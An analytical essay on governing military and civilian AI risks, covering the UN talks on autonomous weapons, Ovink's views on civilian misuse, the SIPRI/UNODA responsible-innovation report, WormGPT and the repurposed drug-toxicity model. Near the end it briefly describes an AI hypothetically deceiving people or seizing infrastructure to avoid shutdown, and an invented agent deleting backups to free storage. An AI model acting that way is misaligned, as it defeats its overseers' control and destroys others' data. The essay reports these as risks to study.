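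In October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which is separate from UNODA, announced a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute is also consulting companies on guidelines for responsible behaviour and studying misuse by armed groups. Ovink had asked for this kind of broad participation. But the guidelines will be voluntary, and the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

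The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start developing rules. The parties gave themselves two years to draw up a text but did not decide whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries support such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose them.

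Guterres therefore missed his target. Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads UNODA, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass might be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Events so far support Afina's doubts about a treaty. Ovink was right that states could make progress without first agreeing on a definition, but his claim that only universal rules can work is untested because no universal rules on these weapons exist.

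Some observers and former military officials now say states should be prepared to negotiate outside the convention, as they did over landmines. The United States and Russia would probably not join such a treaty, at least at first, so it would show how much rules can achieve without them.

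## Why Ovink thinks civilian AI threatens peace, and what he would do

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most AI, which companies and universities develop for other purposes. Ovink thinks this civilian AI is a neglected danger to peace. He argued this in his own name in an essay for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank. The essay is undated, but the latest events it mentions took place in May 2023, so he probably wrote it in mid-2023, soon after he appeared before the Lords.

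### Attention to the wrong risks

Ovink begins the essay by complaining about the public debate. Musk and others had signed the open letter that spring, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for regulation. Ovink thought all of them were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with a human-like ability to turn to any task. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had expected such a machine by 1978. "Suffice it to say, we're not there yet", Ovink wrote, but people could already misuse existing AI.

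He also objected to treating civilian and military AI as separate subjects. People who work on responsible AI mostly study problems such as biased hiring software, while arms control officials study weapons. Neither group pays much attention to the hostile use of civilian products. International talks are divided the same way. In his closing essay on the SIPRI project, Ovink points out that the UN's Global Digital Compact excludes military AI, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons exclude civilian AI.

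This second complaint has better support than the first. The essay shows that AGI was getting a lot of attention, but not that other risks got less as a result. A 2025 report by Boulanin and colleagues offers some evidence that they did. By some accounts, philanthropic funders spent $110–130 million in 2024 on work about existential risks from advanced AI, and critics say this drew researchers away from more immediate harms. But the report also lists the open letters among the events that made people notice AI's dangers to peace, and says that the safety frameworks of the major AI companies all treat misuse as a priority. So the warnings Ovink criticised may well have helped his cause.

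### Why civilian AI is hard to contain

Governments have long dealt with technologies that have both good and harmful uses, but Ovink gives three reasons why AI is harder to control than most of them. Algorithms and data are intangible and change quickly, so they spread easily. Private companies lead the field and want to protect their code and data. And people all over the world have the equipment and skill to repurpose the AI they obtain.

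A case from June 2023 illustrates the last of these. Someone trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on malicious code, phishing templates and compromised business emails, and sold access to the resulting chatbot, WormGPT, for $70 to $5,600. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, its creator was a 23-year-old Portuguese man. He shut down the sales channel after a journalist exposed him, but similar products soon followed.

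Making AI models less secret also makes them easier to spread, a tradeoff that Ovink's essay does not discuss. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests, but outsiders can't check the model. Publishing it lets anyone inspect it, but also lets anyone retrain it. Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* compares ChatGPT and GPT-J in this way, and notes that users often get around ChatGPT's restrictions too.

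Robotics may be the best example of the problem. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist on the SIPRI project's advisory board, and Vincent Boulanin discuss it in IEEE Spectrum's *Navigating the dual-use dilemma*. They think misuse of open robotics research is more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because a homemade robotic weapon requires far fewer resources. They want to keep most robotics work open, but suggest screening the riskiest papers before publication and asking people who download some kinds of code to identify themselves. The same tension is the subject of a longer paper by Righetti and Boulanin (2026), *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*

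### The drug-safety model

Ovink gives an example from chemistry. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company described repurposing a machine-learning model that they normally used to predict which molecules would be toxic, so that they could avoid them. When they adapted it to look for toxicity instead, it suggested 40,000 molecules in six hours.

The researchers tried this because a conference had invited them to look for threats their own work might pose. One of them, Fabio Urbina, told Chemistry World that there was "a blind spot in the scientific community". The result made them uneasy. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided not to narrow the list further or test any of the substances.

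Ovink's description of the model as a tool that could develop potential new chemical weapons is too strong. The model produced a list of molecules that software predicted to be toxic. The Japan Times' *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022) replied that the computer "merely churns out ideas", and that somebody would still have to make and test the substances. It also said AI had not been very good at inventing new drugs. That may change, but better software wouldn't remove the need for laboratory work.

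Biosecurity experts make a similar reply about biological weapons. Boulanin and colleagues report that AI researchers tend to worry that models will make the necessary knowledge easier to get, while biosecurity experts think better access to information is not enough to change the threat. They say that intent, practical ability and money also matter, and that such weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to produce.

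The example does support the narrower claim that a small change of purpose can make a safety tool dangerous, and that its makers may not think of this until someone asks. Ovink thinks the life sciences are better prepared for this than AI because their scientists have long talked to arms control experts. The drug researchers proposed remedies much like his. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* lists ethics training for science and computing students, an industry code of conduct, limits on access to models and a hotline to the authorities.

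### Worried neighbours and junior engineers

Ovink warned the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee of a different danger, which is that neighbouring states may see even a "scrupulously civilian" AI industry as a latent military capacity. A country might train thousands of engineers and build large data centres for its hospitals and banks, and its rival might still respond by arming. Asked whether an AI arms race was inevitable, Ovink said it was not, since the world had stepped back from arms races before.

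This can happen without anyone misusing anything. Responsible engineering can't solve the problem by itself, because the rival is reacting to what the engineers could do rather than what they have done. Governments would have to reassure each other in some other way, for example by being open about what their laboratories are for. Ovink did not propose a way to do this at the hearing.

The compartmentalized work that Ovink described to the committee keeps engineers from seeing the military consequences of their choices, so it also limits how much training them can help. A junior engineer who selects training data will benefit from learning to think about misuse only if the company also tells them enough about the project.

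At the end of the hearing, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked each witness for one recommendation to the British government. Ovink wanted the government to help make peace and security part of normal risk management in AI development, in both civilian and defence work. He had earlier mentioned PRINCE2, a project-management method that spread internationally without formal regulation and that he understood the British government had developed.

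This advice is modest and easier to follow than a treaty, but there is less reason to expect it to spread without pressure than a project management method like PRINCE2. Better project management mostly benefits the company that adopts it. When a company spends a month looking for ways its product could be misused, it pays for the work, but most of the benefit goes to strangers, possibly in another country.

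### Three kinds of risk in the 2025 report

The 2025 report covers more than Ovink's essay did. It divides the dangers of civilian AI into misuse, accidental and structural risks.

Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a harmful way that its makers did not intend. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, when parties were supposed to stay out of the media, a fake audio recording appeared in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He denied it was real, but it went viral and he lost to a candidate friendlier to Russia. People still dispute whether the recording decided the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia helped make it.

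People can misuse almost anything. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Toyota, whose pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist group ISIS. They argue that AI is a particular concern because it lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work at a much larger scale, and may create new ways to do harm. The first two reasons are convincing for fake recordings and cyberattacks. Their evidence for the third is the drug-safety experiment, which has the weakness already described.

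Accidental risks come from the intended use of a system, whether it fails or works as designed. The report's example of a system that works as designed is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers wanted to show each user interesting content, but it also worsened political polarisation. The authors fear that chatbot errors could similarly reduce trust in public information, so that a government might struggle to calm demands for retaliation after a major cyberattack. They present this as a scenario, which is plausible but depends on several steps.

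Structural risks come from AI's effects on societies and on relations between states. The United States restricted China's access to some AI chips, and China's responses included promoting a UN resolution that criticised such export controls. Boulanin and colleagues think that open models may help armed groups and rival armies, while restrictions may lead states that feel left behind to use trade measures or acquire destabilising weapons.

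### What a panel of experts feared

Boulanin and colleagues asked experts from government, universities, civil society and industry to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. They also asked whether generative AI was "game-changing" because it created new threats, or whether it mainly expanded existing threats or changed their character. The averages in this table follow from the counts that Boulanin and colleagues published:

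| Area of misuse | Gave the top score of 5 | Average score | Game-changing | Expands existing threats | Changes their character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Cyber | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Physical | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The experts were clearly most worried about political misuse, such as deception and surveillance. They were less sure that this threat was new. Only slightly more of them called AI game-changing than said it merely expanded or altered existing threats. Only 11 people answered the same question about physical attacks, and they split almost evenly.

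With so few participants, all invited by the organisers, the exercise is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. It also measures how worried the participants were rather than actual harm. Boulanin and colleagues write that AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the many elections of 2024, partly because companies and governments had taken precautions. They also noticed that AI experts tended to stress what the technology newly makes possible, while specialists in a particular threat compared it with earlier technologies and were less impressed.

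### Why companies can't be left to govern themselves

The largest AI companies do a fair amount to prevent misuse. They test their models for knowledge of weapons and hacking, hire people to attack the safeguards, filter harmful answers and monitor users. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when someone has put a weapon on one of its robot dogs. But companies publish few details of their tests. Their representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that too much detail would help attackers. That is reasonable, but without more detail outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good.

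Small firms told the project that misuse was rarely a top priority. They have little money or staff to address it and asked for simple checklists and ways to screen customers. Much university research is theoretical, and doctoral students said they found it hard to imagine how anyone could misuse their work. Many universities have review boards, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior ones often don't. Careers depend on publishing, and researchers get no career benefit from holding back a risky paper.

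Boulanin and colleagues want governments to step in mainly because they see responsible innovation as a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all companies took care, but each has a reason to release its product first. They report that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic brought out similar products sooner than planned. Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI left because they thought the company was not careful enough. In 2025, after the change of government in the United States, Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions.

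The argument is sound, but it seems to require stronger recommendations than the report makes. The report says governments must ensure that minimum standards apply to everyone. Yet its specific advice to states is to support education, build independent testing facilities and help small companies. None of these would penalise a company that cut corners to beat a rival. The recommendations may reflect a realistic view of what governments would accept, since the report describes how AI companies lobbied against legal requirements in the European Union. That lobbying ended in a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

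### How a practitioner assesses a project

In 2025, UNODA and SIPRI launched a handbook by the same three authors, with a framework and a tool for managing risk. It promotes responsible innovation, which has three steps in the 2025 report. A practitioner identifies a project's possible benefits and harms, estimates how likely and how large they are, and uses those estimates to limit or change the design.

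In one of the report's examples, a researcher has written an algorithm that controls a swarm of drones and wants to publish it online. As an illustration, if the researcher applied the three steps to this case, they would begin by listing who might use the algorithm, such as rescue teams searching a forest, but also an army or an armed group planning an attack. It helps to ask people from other fields, because they are likely to think of uses that an engineer would miss.

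Next, the researcher would consider how much the algorithm adds to what an attacker can already do. If it runs on cheap commercial drones and needs little further work, the risk is higher than if it works only in simulation. An attack on a crowd would also be far more serious than a nuisance flight over an airport fence.

The last step is to choose a response. The report's suggestions include consulting the university's ethics board, leaving problematic details out of the paper, releasing a version with reduced capabilities and checking that research partners are trustworthy. A company selling drones could also program them to stay out of sensitive areas.

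Estimating the risk is the hardest part. Before OpenAI released its early language models, its testers looked mainly for malicious software and misleading political content. They did not expect users to produce spam for a dubious medical product or role-play racist fantasies. The Frontier Model Forum has said it is difficult to decide when a model "significantly" improves someone's ability to make a biological weapon. If specialists have trouble with such judgements, a student with a checklist will too, but the student may still notice a danger nobody had considered.

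### Present misuse and loss of control

Ovink's 2023 essay treats the idea that AI might escape human control mostly as a distraction. The 2025 report takes it more seriously. It says people did not consider this a realistic possibility until very recently, but that advances in AI had "changed the equation", and it cites a warning from the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The report describes how an AI system might deceive people or seize critical infrastructure to avoid being shut down, but stresses that many in the field find this highly implausible.

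The report, which Ovink wrote with two other people, concludes that known and speculative risks need attention at the same time, and that work on one need not come at the expense of the other. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint in the essay, but because the report was a joint work, it doesn't prove that he changed his mind. In his closing essay on the project, which he wrote alone, he mentions AGI only as one of several scenarios whose likelihood experts debate.

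The essay's contrast between present misuse and hypothetical AGI also leaves out accidents, which can happen without misuse or superhuman AI. To take an invented example, a company might tell an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent might delete another department's backups because that was the quickest way. In the 2025 report's terms this is an accidental risk, and Boulanin and colleagues say that agents which work for long periods without direct human guidance need their own risk evaluations and safeguards.

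Ovink argued in 2023 that the urgent risks are the ones existing systems present. If he is right, those risks include some failures of control. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns both that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is attacking them and that existing models are already useful to attackers.

Ovink was still right that misuse needed attention straight away. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write threatening notes. But the two problems call for partly different precautions. Checking who is using a system may stop a criminal but do nothing when the system uses harmful means to complete a legitimate user's task. An engineer who has learned to ask only who might misuse a product could miss that second problem.

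### Whether training engineers reduces misuse

No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether people who attended the project's workshops or used its handbook acted differently afterward. A useful study would compare them with similar engineers who had no training, and look at whether they assessed risks before publishing or changed a design as a result. It still wouldn't show how much misuse these precautions prevented.

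The indirect evidence is mixed. In a post for the project's blog, for which Ovink is the contact, the underwater-robotics engineer Leonard Günzel cites research by Erin Cech at three American universities, which found that engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their studies. This suggests that education affects how engineers think about their responsibilities and that universities could do better, but it doesn't show that a two-day workshop would reverse the decline. The drug researchers are a more encouraging case, because they needed only an invitation to think about misuse to find a danger in their own model and handle it with restraint.

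Education has less effect when one careless or hostile person is enough to cause the harm. Well-trained engineers could not have stopped somebody from retraining GPT-J once its code was public. They might have influenced the decision to publish it, which is when Ovink wants to reach them, but managers at a company in a hurry can overrule their engineers. Ovink acknowledges part of this in his closing essay, where he writes that progress on responsible innovation is uneven and vulnerable to competitive and political pressure.

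Many leading AI companies also committed, at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish frameworks describing how they reduce the risks of their advanced models. Boulanin and colleagues say that what the companies have published is still very general. They want companies to let vetted outsiders test models without the usual safety restrictions.

Outside testers could give engineers' concerns more weight inside a company, and if every large competitor had to meet the same standards, taking care would put each of them at less of a disadvantage. That would address the collective action problem more directly than a handbook can. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when the market or the political mood changes. The Seoul commitments also came from leading developers, whereas the small firms that Boulanin and colleagues consulted felt far less equipped to deal with misuse.
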